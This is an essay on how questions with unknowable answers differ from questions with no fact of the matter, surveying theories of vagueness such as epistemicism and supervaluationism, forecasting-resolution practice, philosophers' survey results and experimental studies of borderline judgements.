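# Unknowable Answers and Questions with No Fact of the Matter: How to Tell Them Apart, and Why It Matters for AI Oversight

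## Two reasons why a question may have no available answer

A question may have no available answer for two reasons. Either an answer exists but nobody can find it, or no answer exists, in which case philosophers say there is "no fact of the matter". The distinction comes up in logic, metaphysics, and the philosophy of language and mathematics. It now also matters in practice to people who grade AI systems' answers, because "nobody can find out" and "there is nothing to find out" are correct replies to different questions.

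A question with an unknowable answer can look the same as a question with no fact of the matter. Did Julius Caesar have an even number of hairs on his head when he died? Does a height of 1.8 metres make a man tall? Nobody can honestly answer yes or no to either.

With Caesar the trouble is lost evidence. Suetonius, in *The Life of Julius Caesar*, reports that baldness troubled him and that he used to comb his scanty hair forward, but no count survives and neither does the head. Still, the hairs were there. Once someone decides what to do about a loose one caught among the rest, there were so many of them, and that number was odd or even. With the man of 1.8 metres nothing has gone missing. Anyone can have his height to the millimetre, and the heights of all his countrymen besides, and be no further on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses him as a standard example: he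 is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and neither measurement nor reflection on the word will decide it. (Caesar's head supplies a question of this sort too. Was he bald, with some hair left to comb? An exact count might not help.)

### The basic terms

A question is *determinate* if it has a correct answer, whether or not anyone can find it. It is *indeterminate*, or there is *no fact of the matter*, if nothing, known or unknown, makes one answer correct rather than another. A being who knew everything would know whether Caesar had an even number of hairs, but if asked whether the man is tall, it might be able to give only his height.

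*Unknowable* always needs a qualifier because it covers three grades. Some things are unknowable in practice because the evidence exists but nobody could ever collect it, as with the number of grains of sand on a long beach this morning. Others become unknowable when evidence is lost. Someone could have counted Caesar's hairs on the day he died, but no one can now. Still others are unknowable in principle because no evidence could ever have reached anyone. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (Field, 2000) gives the example of certain details of the inside of a black hole in a universe with indeterministic laws.

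Being unknowable in principle is different from having no answer, and Field gives a good historical example. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could tell whether two suitably distant events were absolutely simultaneous. Lorentz thought there was a fact about this anyway, while Einstein thought there was none. Nearly everyone has taken this to be a real disagreement, and in 1987 the physicist John Bell proposed reviving Lorentz's theory to make better sense of quantum mechanics. So the contrast between what Field calls "the unverifiable but factual and the nonfactual" can matter in science even where no observation bears on it directly.

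Two logical principles come up whenever someone claims that a question has no answer. *Bivalence* is the principle that every statement is either true or false. *Excluded middle* is the law "P or not P". The two are easy to confuse, and Rumfitt (2018), in *Bivalence and Determinacy*, sets out what is needed to derive bivalence from excluded middle. Take the statement that a certain man is tall. By excluded middle, he is tall or he is not. If he is, things are as the statement says, so it is true. If he is not, it is false. The statement is therefore either true or false.

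The argument goes back to Aristotle and looks unanswerable, but it relies on more than excluded middle. It also needs proof by cases, the rule that whatever follows from each of two alternatives follows from "one or the other". And it needs the statement to say just one thing. Rumfitt puts that last condition on a statement *u* as follows:

$$\forall P\,\forall Q\,\big[(\mathrm{Say}(u,P)\wedge \mathrm{Say}(u,Q))\rightarrow(P\leftrightarrow Q)\big]$$

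The condition is that if *u* can be taken to say that P and can equally be taken to say that Q, then P holds exactly when Q does. Rumfitt calls a statement that meets this condition "determinate". His use of the word is narrower than the one above because it concerns what a statement says and leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter.

Philosophers who resist the argument do so at different points. Bertrand Russell gave up excluded middle for vague language, and he thought all language is vague to some degree. Rumfitt keeps bivalence for statements about the future but drops it for some statements of higher set theory, because they have no single meaning, and for vague statements, because proof by cases fails there. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) examines a position that keeps both principles and still allows indeterminacy. On this position, a statement is true or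 false, but it is unsettled which. So whether someone accepts bivalence is a poor guide to whether they think every question has a settled answer.

### Other questions that lack a plain answer

Many questions without a ready answer belong to neither group, and some of these are merely unsolved. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* (Dorr, 2003) contrasts the question whether there is intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy with the question whether a glass two-thirds full is "pretty full". People hesitate over both, but only their hesitation about the planets comes from a lack of information.

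Dorr also describes a way to test for the difference. Suppose a woman can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full. If someone who cannot see it asks her whether it is at least 65 per cent full, "I don't know" is the right answer. If he asks whether it is pretty full, "I don't know" will mislead him, because he will conclude that she cannot see the glass very well. "It's about two-thirds full" would be more helpful. The test depends on her wanting to inform him, and it shows how people use the words rather than what the facts are, but it does distinguish two kinds of reluctance to answer.

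People can mistake an unsolved question for an indeterminate one for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes *relative* borderline cases, where the question is clear but our means of answering it are inadequate, from *absolute* ones, where the question itself is incomplete. For example, whether a boy is obese may be unclear from looking at him but clear once his mother calculates his body mass index. Detectives once could not tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder, until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. A case is absolute only if no possible method would settle it, and nobody can survey all possible methods. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though people may take "Where does a snake's tail begin?" for a joke with no answer. Deciding too early that there is no fact of the matter stops people from looking for one.

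The ambiguous question "Is a woman of forty a child?" is two questions, because "child" can mean someone's offspring or a young person. Once the speaker says which she means, the answer is clear. Choosing a sense does not remove vagueness, though. "Young person" still has borderline cases, and the speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" just by intending it.

Other questions rest on a false presupposition. The question "In what year did Caesar become emperor?" has no answer because he never became emperor, so the right response is to correct the question.

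Matters of taste are harder to classify. Field mentions the question of whether chocolate or coffee ice cream is better, and says that one is tempted to deny that it has an objective answer. So questions of taste may also have no fact of the matter, in a broad sense. But someone who loves coffee ice cream and dislikes chocolate is not a borderline case. She can say which she prefers, but there is no standard that binds other people.

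### Five cases and four views

The dispute over which questions have answers has been fought mainly over five sorts of case.

When a record burns and no copy survives, nobody can find out what it contained. Most people assume that it had definite contents, but one can reasonably ask what makes this true once no trace remains.

Vague words such as "tall" and "bald" have *borderline cases*, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. Such a word may have an exact boundary that nobody can find, or it may have no exact boundary.

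Statements about the open future are called *future contingents*. They concern events that may or may not happen, such as a sea battle tomorrow. No one knows today whether the battle will happen, and philosophers disagree about whether there is yet a fact to know.

The best-known example in mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms of set theory, which leaves open whether it has a truth value at all.

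The problem takes a different form when we interpret what people meant. Physics before Newton did not distinguish mass from weight, so "heavier than" might have compared either one. A historian with a record of every use of the phrase might still be unable to tell which it meant. In that case, either she lacks some further evidence or there is no fact about which it meant.

These cases may have little in common. Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, points out that vague words give rise to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. The open future and the continuum hypothesis, he notes, have nothing to do with this paradox. Vagueness is therefore at most one kind of indeterminacy, and an account that fits it may not fit the other cases.

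Four general views compete over the cases:

- Every clear question has an answer, and talk of "no fact of the matter" covers up ignorance or a badly put question.
- There is no fact without possible evidence, so a question on which nothing could ever bear has no answer.
- Meaning can leave a question open, because the way people use a word does not decide every case.
- The world itself can be unsettled, however exact the words and however good the evidence.

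Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, applies three of these explanations to the question of whether a bluish-green chair is blue. The use of "blue" may not fix sharp conditions for applying the word. The chair may be either blue or not blue, even though a person who knows its exact shade still cannot tell which. Or the indefiniteness may have nothing to do with words or knowledge. The appeal to usage seems the natural explanation for a chair, and Eklund quotes David Lewis's remark that "vagueness is semantic indecision". Nobody has chosen official borders for the word "outback", for example. But Eklund adds that the remark is beside the point if the question is whether the future is open.

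Some philosophers find it unintelligible that the world itself might be unsettled. Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, reply that everyone already has a general notion of indefiniteness, and that we need only add that its source is sometimes the world and not our representation of it. They offer no analysis in more basic terms and think none is available. Eklund is not persuaded, since one could defend "metaphysical ambiguity" in the same way, but he agrees that the idea of an unsettled world makes sense for quantum physics or the future.

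The view that every clear question has an answer has the simplest argument of the four, though it may seem the least natural. Field presents the argument as a puzzle, which he credits to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Joe is either rich or not rich. If he is rich, it is a fact that he is rich, and if he is not, it is a fact that he is not. Either way there is a fact of the matter, and the same reasoning applies to any other clear question. Barnett, in *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy* (2003), reaches the same result by contradiction. If it were unsettled whether Jud is bald, it would not be true that he is bald, and it would not be true that he is not bald. But then he would be not bald and also not not bald, which is a contradiction. Barnett would rather accept the argument and explain away the impression that some questions, such as how many clouds are in the sky, have no answer.

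Field finds the conclusion "beyond belief", at least if it means that whether Joe is rich is a hidden fact like the state of a black hole's interior. This objection rests on a strong intuition and leaves open which step is wrong. Anyone who agrees with him has to reject something that looks like plain logic: excluded middle, proof by cases, or the step from "Joe is rich" to "it is a settled fact that Joe is rich".

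### How a forecasting site draws the line

The distinction also comes up outside philosophy, such as when people score forecasts. Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people put probabilities on future events. Most of its yes-or-no questions resolve as Yes or No, and the forecasters then receive scores. But a question can also resolve as "Ambiguous" when "reality is not clear", because reports conflict or the source that was going to supply the answer has disappeared. It can be "Annulled" when reality is clear "but the question is not", because the wording did not provide for what happened or one of the question's assumptions failed.

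The labels can be confusing, because a question with an ambiguous word in it may be "Annulled" rather than "Ambiguous". Until April 2023, Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both kinds of question. It separated them so that forecasters could see why a question had failed. For example, one older question asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026, but Facebook had done so before the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", even though what had happened was clear and the problem was the question's false assumption that Facebook had not yet introduced the feature.

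These labels only roughly match the philosophical distinction. "Annulled" covers false presuppositions and careless drafting as well as vagueness, and "Ambiguous" does not require that the answer be permanently unavailable. But the two problems need different fixes. Administrators look for an equivalent when a data source shuts down, but more data won't fix faulty wording, so in that case they must clarify the text early or annul the question.

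Metaculus doesn't score either kind of question. It says scoring an unclear question would be unfair, because two careful people may read the text differently and one would get a bad score through no fault of her own. For some important questions, it appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group whose ruling counts as the resolution. That gives forecasters something definite to predict, but it also makes the question partly about what the council will decide.

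### How philosophers divide

Philosophers have not settled the matter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 cover 1,785 philosophers, and one question was whether vagueness is epistemic (a kind of ignorance), semantic (a feature of meaning) or metaphysical (a feature of the world). Of the 1,431 who answered it, 52.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards the semantic view, 24.2 per cent the epistemic and 20.8 per cent the metaphysical. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Counting only those who chose a single answer, the figures are 42.6, 16.3 and 15.2 per cent. So a sizeable minority, about a sixth to a quarter of respondents, supports the epistemic view, with the hidden boundary that Field cannot believe in.

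No option on that question matches the view that there is no fact where there could be no evidence. The closest option in the survey is probably the "epistemic" theory of truth, which ties truth to what people could know or justify and drew 10.2 per cent.

Of the 478 people who answered a question on whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value, 37.7 per cent said that it does, 28.7 per cent said that it does not, and 33.7 per cent gave some other answer. Another 632 skipped the question or said that they did not know enough about it, so the result describes a small, self-selected group.

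The survey also let respondents decline to take sides, with options such as "agnostic", "too unclear to answer" and "no fact of the matter". But in one of its comparisons between 2009 and 2020, PhilPapers scored accepting a view as 100, rejecting it as 0, and each of these three answers as 50. A philosopher who does not know the answer therefore gets the same score as one who thinks there is none.

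## Vague words: a hidden boundary or none

Philosophers who call vagueness a kind of ignorance and philosophers who call it a feature of meaning are trying to solve the same old puzzle. Eubulides of Miletus posed it in the fourth century BCE about grains of wheat, and its name, the *sorites* paradox, comes from the Greek word for a heap. It works just as well with the heights of grown men in one country:

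1. A man of 2,000 millimetres is tall.
2. If a man of any given height is tall, then so is a man one millimetre shorter.
3. Therefore a man of 1,500 millimetres is tall.

Applying the one-millimetre premise five hundred times leads from the two-metre man to the conclusion that a man of a metre and a half is tall, and each application is an elementary inference. But a man of that height is not tall, so the one-millimetre premise is the obvious one to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician George Boolos with noticing that this premise is stronger than it looks, because it also implies that if a two-metre man is tall, then so is a man half a metre shorter.

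Rejecting the premise is therefore easy enough, but by ordinary logic, if it is false, there is an exact boundary, a height at which a man is tall although a man one millimetre shorter is not. Hardly anyone believes in such a boundary on first hearing.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, the best known of whom are Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, hold that vague words have hidden boundaries. On their view, there is a minimum height for being tall, exact to the millimetre, but nobody can know what it is. Whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall is therefore a factual question, like the one about Caesar's hairs, except that someone could once have counted the hairs, while no one has ever been in a position to find the minimum height.

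Williamson's main argument is that the alternative contradicts itself. Suppose someone says of a borderline man that the statement "he is tall" is neither true nor false. Write P for the statement, and grant two things that sound like definitions: "P" is true just if P, and "P" is false just if not P. Then:

1. "P" is not true, and "P" is not false. (This is the supposition.)
2. Since "P" is true just if P, and "P" is not true, it follows that not P.
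3. Since "P" is false just if not P, and "P" is not false, it follows that not not P.
4. So not P, and also not not P, which is a contradiction.

The argument has the same form as Barnett's about whether Jud is bald, but it uses principles about truth. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, calls the principle about "true" the Disquotational Scheme, since it lets a speaker drop the quotation marks. He opposes epistemicism and thinks the argument fails. So do Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'The Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*.

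Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, show that someone who believes some statements lack truth values can avoid the contradiction by rejecting step 2 or step 3, depending on what "not" means in "he is not tall". If "he is not tall" is true only when "he is tall" is false, step 2 fails, because a statement that is not true might merely lack a truth value. If "he is not tall" is true whenever "he is tall" is anything other than true, step 2 holds, but step 3 fails because it is no longer correct that "P" is false exactly when not P.

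People ordinarily treat "it's true that he's tall" as a long-winded way of saying "he's tall". Anyone who uses this reply to defend "neither true nor false" has to say that the two aren't always equivalent, at least when "not" is involved. The epistemicist keeps the equivalence and accepts a hidden boundary instead. Whether that is the better choice depends on how believable one can make the boundary.

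Williamson tries to make a hidden boundary believable by using *margins for error* to explain why nobody could find it. *Brute Ignorance*, a paper on the limits of such explanations, introduces the idea with Aron, who glances at a theatre audience and estimates that it contains 100 people. Suppose he happens to be right. He still doesn't know that there are exactly 100, because his eyesight is imperfect and he could easily have made the same estimate if there had been 99 or 101. But he can know that there are more than, say, 50, because he wouldn't have estimated 100 for so small a crowd.

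Now suppose that "tall" begins at exactly 1,823 millimetres. A woman has just measured a man at 1,823 millimetres, and she judges him tall. She is right, but she would have said the same of a man of 1,822 millimetres, and she would have been wrong. So she is right by luck, which is not knowledge. In general, someone can know that a man of *n* millimetres is tall only if a man one millimetre shorter is tall as well:

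$$\mathrm{Known}\big(\mathrm{Tall}(n)\big)\rightarrow \mathrm{Tall}(n-1)$$

When *n* is 1,823 the right-hand side is false, so nobody knows that a man of that height is tall. Nobody can therefore know that 1,823 is the boundary, and the same reasoning applies wherever the boundary lies. The real margin is presumably much wider than a millimetre, which would explain why people are unsure about a whole band of heights.

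The formula resembles the one-millimetre premise, and an epistemicist can say that people accept the premise because they confuse the two. But if someone knows that a man of *n* millimetres is tall, it follows only that a man of *n* − 1 is tall, not that anyone knows this, so the formula, unlike the premise, cannot simply be applied again to the result.

Aron could count the audience, but the woman with the tape measure has already measured her man to the millimetre. Williamson thinks that the boundary of "tall" depends on how a great many people use the word. If people had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have been a little higher or lower, but she could not have detected the shift and would have judged exactly as she does now. That makes the boundary unknowable in principle, so a better instrument would not help.

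Margins for error explain why we would miss a boundary if there were one, but they give no reason to think there is one. The case for a boundary therefore still depends on the argument about truth.

Many philosophers grant that a hidden boundary is logically possible but cannot take the idea seriously. People apply "tall" by eye, disagree with one another and change their minds. These philosophers don't see how such usage could make the word begin at 1,823 millimetres rather than 1,822. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objector who finds this about as likely as the words on the page coming to life.

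Williamson replies that the objector expects too simple a link between use and meaning. He compares the boundary to a tornado in Kansas that a butterfly in Tokyo may have set off. The tornado has causes, even though nobody could ever work them out. In the same way, millions of small facts about use may fix an exact boundary in a way that nobody can trace. He adds that a statement is false by default unless something makes it true. So if use does not do enough to make "tall" true of a man of 182 centimetres, he is not tall, and there is no third possibility.

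The weather comparison answers the complaint that nobody can see how use would fix a line, but it is a weaker reply to the complaint that use fixes no line. Physics gives us independent grounds for thinking that there will be definite weather in Kansas next year, while for "tall" we have only the argument about truth. The default rule also has a problem, because "use does enough to make him tall" itself looks vague. An epistemicist will say that this condition has a hidden boundary too, which is consistent but won't persuade anyone who found the first boundary incredible.

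Sorensen instead suggests that the statement that a borderline man is tall is true or false, but that we cannot know which because nothing makes it true or false. He therefore does not have to explain how use fixes the boundary, but his view brings epistemicism close to the rival view that there is no fact of the matter. If "no fact of the matter" means that nothing makes one answer correct rather than the other, Sorensen seems to accept that there is none while keeping bivalence.

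Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, also objects that on the epistemic view we do not fully understand our own words. An epistemicist may reply that a person can say "whoever broke the clock had better own up" and understand it perfectly well without knowing who did it. Wright answers that she at least knows what someone must have done to fit the description. With "red", we would not know even what kind of exact property the word stands for. It might be a physical property, a sharply bounded segment of the colour wheel, or something else, and he sees no basis for deciding. "Tall" is a misleadingly easy case, because its boundary would obviously be a height.

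### Meaning left open

On the chief rival view, how people use a word settles some cases and leaves others open. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. There is nothing to discover about whether 14 is nice, because whoever introduced the word gave it incomplete rules. One could complete them by counting 14 as nice or as not nice, and either decision would add to the word's meaning without changing the meaning it already had.

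An *admissible sharpening* of a vague word is a way of making it exact that respects all its clear cases. Supervaluationism, the view that Fine defended in this paper, says that a statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening and false if it is false on every one. A statement that is true on some and false on others is neither. (Philosophers use the same device for the open future, with possible futures in place of sharpenings.)

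Suppose "tall" may start anywhere from 178 to 186 centimetres. In whole centimetres there are nine sharpenings, each with a different starting height. A man of 190 centimetres is tall on all nine, and a man of 175 is tall on none. A man of 182 is tall on the five that start at 182 or below, but not on the four that start at 183 or above.

| Statement about a man of 182 cm | "Tall" begins at 178 to 182 | "Tall" begins at 183 to 186 | Result |
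|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | true | false | neither |
| He is not tall | false | true | neither |
| He is tall or he is not | true | true | true |
| He is tall and he is not | false | false | false |
| If he is tall, a man of 184 cm is tall | true | true | true |

"He is tall" and "he is not tall" both lack a truth value, but "he is tall or he is not tall" is true. So excluded middle holds even though bivalence fails. The bottom row also shows that there are truths about how borderline cases are related, even where no single case has an answer. Fine calls these relations *penumbral connections*.

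Fine prefers sharpenings to a third truth value, "indefinite", mainly because of cases like the following. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both, while "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. But both statements join two indefinite parts with "and", so any rule that uses only the truth values of the parts must give both statements the same value. Theories on which truth comes in degrees have the same problem. On the usual version, if "Donald is bald" is half true, then so is "Donald is bald and he isn't". Sharpenings get both of Fine's examples right, because some admissible ways of drawing the lines make the blob pink and small, but none makes it pink and red.

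The sorites now has a simple solution: every sharpening has a cut-off, so the one-millimetre premise is false on every sharpening, and therefore false. But this seems to bring back the hidden boundary. On every sharpening some height is the cut-off, so it is true that some height is the cut-off. Yet "The cut-off is 180 centimetres" is true on only one sharpening in nine, as is the same claim about 181 or any other candidate. The supervaluationist has to assert that there is a cut-off while denying, of each height, that it is true to call it the cut-off. Critics find this less than honest, because she seems to claim that there is a boundary and then take the claim back when pressed.

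Fine replies that "some" works the same way "or" does. "He is tall or he is not" is true because one half is true on some sharpenings and the other half is true on the rest. "Some height is the cut-off" is true in the same way, with the height changing from one sharpening to the next. Ambiguous sentences are similar. If John has gone to the river to fish, "John went to the bank" is true in one sense and false in the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever kind of bank the speaker means.

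The comparison with ambiguity helps but does not settle the matter. We would normally ask a speaker which kind of bank she meant before calling her sentence true, but someone who says "tall" has no exact meaning to give us. Fine accepts this difference. He likens ambiguity to several superimposed pictures, and vagueness to one unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. So his reply shows that the odd behaviour of "some" follows from a general rule and is not an exception made for the sorites. The behaviour is still odd, though, because people who say that some height is the cut-off usually think this commits them to a particular height being the cut-off.

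The word "definitely" causes further trouble for supervaluationism. On this view, "definitely tall" means tall on every sharpening. Whenever "he is tall" is true, so is "he is definitely tall", which makes the inference from one to the other valid. But "if he is tall, he is definitely tall" is not true of the man of 182 centimetres, because on a sharpening where "tall" begins at 180 centimetres he is tall without being definitely tall. So a supervaluationist cannot always assume something, draw a conclusion from it and then assert the corresponding "if" sentence. Proof by contradiction needs similar restrictions. Epistemicists keep all these forms of reasoning and consider this a strong point in favour of their view.

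A supervaluationist who accepts both excluded middle and the principle that "P" is true if and only if P must also accept bivalence, by an argument that Rumfitt sets out. Fine responds by distinguishing two notions of truth. One obeys the principle and is exactly as vague as the sentence it applies to. The other, which he regards as the ordinary one, means *definitely* true, and it allows some sentences to be neither true nor false.

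*Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) defends a "resolute" version of supervaluationism that keeps classical logic and the principle about truth, and accepts that every such statement is true or false. Williamson had anticipated this version and said that nothing articulate would remain of supervaluationism, but the paper argues that it does not collapse into epistemicism. The result is much like the position Williams examines, on which one sharpening is correct but it is unsettled which.

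If that is coherent, supporters of the two main views can agree about which inferences are valid and about bivalence. Both can even say "there is a cut-off, and nobody can say where". They would still disagree about whether there is a fact about where the cut-off lies that a better-informed being would know.

### Borderline cases of borderline cases

The range from 178 to 186 centimetres was too neat. If "tall" has no exact boundary, it is hard to believe that "borderline tall" has two. For some men, it should be unclear whether they are borderline. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*, and it is a problem for any view that puts a zone between the tall and the not tall, because the zone needs boundaries too.

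Supervaluationists usually respond that "admissible" is vague too. Suppose it is unsettled whether "tall" may start as high as 186 centimetres. A man of 185 centimetres is tall on all the other sharpenings. If 186 is admissible, he is a borderline case, and if it is not, he is simply tall. So it is unsettled whether he is borderline, as supervaluationists want. But then where do the unclearly admissible sharpenings begin? Answering that requires a further level of vagueness, and so on with no natural stopping place.

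Fine saw no good level at which to stop either. He thought the levels might eventually end, so that anything which "smacks of being a borderline case" counts as a clear borderline case. The only alternative he saw was that no level has an exact set of admissible sharpenings, in which case "what language meant would be an intrinsically vague fact". Vagueness would then be in the world after all, if only in facts about meaning.

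Some philosophers deny that any such hierarchy exists. They point out that nobody talks about borderline borderline borderline cases. Defenders of the hierarchy reply that people also avoid saying they know that they know that they know something, but such statements may still make sense.

Epistemicists have an easier time here. For them, a borderline case is one that we cannot know about, and people do not always know what they know. Take the largest number n such that Aron knows the audience has at least n people. If it had exactly n, his margin for error would prevent him from knowing that it did not have slightly fewer, so he would not know that it had at least n. For all he knows, it does have exactly n. He therefore cannot know that he knows it has at least n. Similarly, we know some men to be tall without knowing that we know it, so the edge of the borderline zone is as hard to find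 as the boundary between tall and not tall within it.

But margins for error do not explain every case of this kind. *Brute Ignorance* describes Nora, whose class meets a hundred times in one of two rooms. She has a timetable, and she learns that it is wrong about exactly one day. It seems that she still knows where the class will meet on some of the other days, but the timetable is equally good evidence about all of them, and there is no scale with nearer and farther cases. The paper suggests that it is indeterminate which days she knows about. If so, the word "know" has some of the indeterminacy that epistemicists hoped to use it to explain. An epistemicist can reply that "know" also has a hidden boundary, but a margin for error will not explain why that boundary is hidden.

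Fine has since changed his mind about vagueness, and by 2020 he held that no case is borderline on its own. If someone leads you down the line of men millimetre by millimetre, asking whether each is tall, you have to withhold judgement somewhere, but there need not be a particular man about whom you must withhold it. On his view, you can never deny that a given man is tall or not tall, but you can refuse to assert it of the whole line at once, because that would imply a cut-off. Williamson objects that the resulting logic invalidates too many harmless inferences.

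### Dorr and Wright on what we may claim

All the views so far accept that we do not know whether the borderline man is tall. Williamson's argument relies on little more than this kind of ignorance claim and bivalence. If a man is a borderline case of thinness, "he is thin" is still either true or false, and since we don't know that he is thin and don't know that he isn't, we are ignorant of something. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, notes that Williamson expects his opponents to attack bivalence but never considers one who rejects the claim that we don't know.

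Dorr thinks that the reluctance to say yes or no does not come from ignorance. His comparison between "pretty full" and "at least 65 per cent full" showed that "I don't know" suits only one of the two questions. He explains the reluctance with a story about two explorers who look separately for fruit trees and can only hoot or yelp. A hoot leads the listener to expect more fruit, and a yelp leads him to expect less. When he relies on the noise to learn that there is a tree at all, the finder has to make one or the other. But if he can already see that she has found a tree, though not how much fruit is on it, and the tree has a middling number, say 65, either noise would make him less confident of the real number, so she keeps quiet. She would do so even if she had counted every fruit, and learning more about the tree would not give her a reason to make a noise.

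An answer can be misleading even when there is a fact of the matter. If a glass contains three drops of water, "yes" is a misleading reply to "is there water in the glass?", though there clearly is. Dorr uses the conventions of the language to distinguish this kind of case from indeterminacy. Answering "no" about the three drops breaks those conventions, while answering "yes" does not. There is no such difference between the two answers for the glass that is two-thirds full.

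His view conflicts with something nearly everyone accepts, that if it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, nobody knows whether it is. Suppose the woman looking at it is ignorant of nothing. Then if the glass is pretty full, she knows it. She doesn't know it, so the glass is not pretty full. But by the same reasoning, it is not the case that the glass is not pretty full, which contradicts the first conclusion.

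The view requires denying that indeterminacy always rules out knowledge. This has a strange consequence. If the glass is pretty full, she knows that it is, and if it isn't, she knows that it isn't, but it is unsettled which of these she knows. Dorr's account of why people hesitate is still persuasive, and one can accept it without accepting his conclusion about knowledge. An epistemicist could agree that we usually avoid a plain "yes" so as not to mislead, and add that we also don't know where the boundary is.

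Wright is more cautious than either side. *On Being in a Quandary* treats indeterminacy as a kind of bafflement. Someone in a quandary about whether a man is tall does not know whether he is, knows no way of finding out, and does not know whether there is one. She has no right to claim either that there is a hidden answer or that there isn't.

This refusal to take sides affects which inferences she can make. Wright recommends intuitionistic logic, in which P does not follow from "not not P". Williamson's derivation of a contradiction is still valid in this logic, and it shows that "he is tall" cannot be neither true nor false. Concluding that it is therefore true or false would require cancelling a double negation, which Wright does not allow. He likewise agrees that the one-millimetre premise of the sorites leads to absurdity and so must be false, but he does not conclude that there is a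 height at which "tall" begins.

*The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* similarly holds that two people can disagree about a borderline case without either having done anything wrong, whereas in a clear case at least one of them must have fallen short in some way. This fits ordinary experience better than a hidden boundary does, since we do not usually think that if two people argue over whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, one of them must be making a mistake.

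But Wright's view has difficulties too. It seems undeniable that if some heights in a finite list are tall and others are not, then one of the tall ones is the smallest. That principle implies a sharp boundary, so Wright cannot accept it for vague words. He also cannot assert that the borderline man is either tall or not tall. Williamson accepts that statement, and so did Fine in 1975, although Fine admitted that it is counterintuitive.

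### What people say about a man of middling height

*On the psychology of vague predicates* (Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, 1999), which Williamson co-wrote, reports how 652 students at Italian universities answered questionnaires about ordinary vague words. One group of 320 wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and another group of 332 wrote down the greatest height that makes it false. In the first trial the averages were 178.3 and 167.2 centimetres, a gap of about 11 centimetres. In another trial, students gave the heights at which a man is tall or not tall, without the words "true" and "false" in the question, and the gap was 21 centimetres. The same questions about other words, such as "old" and "mountain", also produced gaps.

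Supervaluationists would expect a gap, since on their view neither answer is true in the middle. The gap counts against *subvaluationism*, on which a statement is true if it is true on at least one sharpening, because that theory predicts an overlap, with the same men both tall and not tall. But Bonini and colleagues concluded that people treat "tall" as having an exact boundary and are unsure where it is. People would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so each group answers cautiously, which leaves a gap between their answers.

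Both explanations fit the averages. The design also limits what one can conclude. Different students answered the two questions, so the gap is between groups, and no individual student could have left a height out.

Alxatib and Pelletier put both questions to the same people. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man the students marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell". The man in the middle was 5′11″, which is about 180 centimetres, and these are the percentages for him:

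| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1 | 44.7 | 9.2 |
| He is not tall | 25.0 | 67.1 | 7.9 |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7 | 40.8 | 14.5 |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9 | 42.1 | 3.9 |

Many more students rejected "he is tall" than accepted "he is not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier take this as support for a gap, because in a gap one can deny both sentences. They also think that if the students had felt ignorant, more of them would have marked "can't tell". A referee suggested that people may avoid "can't tell" even when it is the honest answer, because it sounds like giving up. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that cautious students should then have rejected "he is tall and not tall", but nearly 45 per cent called it true.

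That last figure is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary logic. "He is tall and not tall" is false on every sharpening, and it is also false if there is a hidden boundary. Of the 34 students who called it true, about a third had called "he is tall" and "he is not tall" both false. Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people choose between a strong and a weak reading of the word. On their account, "tall" on its own means tall on every sharpening. That reading would make "tall and not tall" nonsense, so listeners switch to the weak one, on which he is tall on some sharpenings and not on others, and take the speaker to mean that he is borderline.

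Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found much the same with a different task. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of shapes, with a circle far from a square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated a single sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). One version of the sentence described the circle as both near the square and not near it, and the other described it as neither. Each version had a longer and a shorter wording. About half the students (76) gave ratings that rose towards the middle pairs and then fell. Only 14 gave every pair a 1, as one would expect from people who reject all contradictions.

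Students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline, so the average rating for each pair is misleading. It never went above 4.1, which looks like the lukewarm agreement predicted by a theory on which contradictions can be half true. But the average of each student's highest rating was 5.3, and more than half of the students gave at least one rating of 6 or 7.

Ripley defends the view that such contradictions are true, and he thinks his results fit it well. He thinks context could also explain the results, if "near" keeps the same meaning throughout the sentence but the range of distances it applies to shifts partway through. A shift in meaning would not explain them, because students agreed just as readily with the shorter wording "the circle both is and isn't near the square", which contains "near" only once. Epistemicists and supervaluationists would have to say that the students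 were mistaken, and Ripley knows of no existing account of why they would make this mistake. The philosopher Égré explains the pattern of agreement with "tall and not tall" differently, deriving it from a model in which people perceive sizes with some random noise and apply a standard that can shift.

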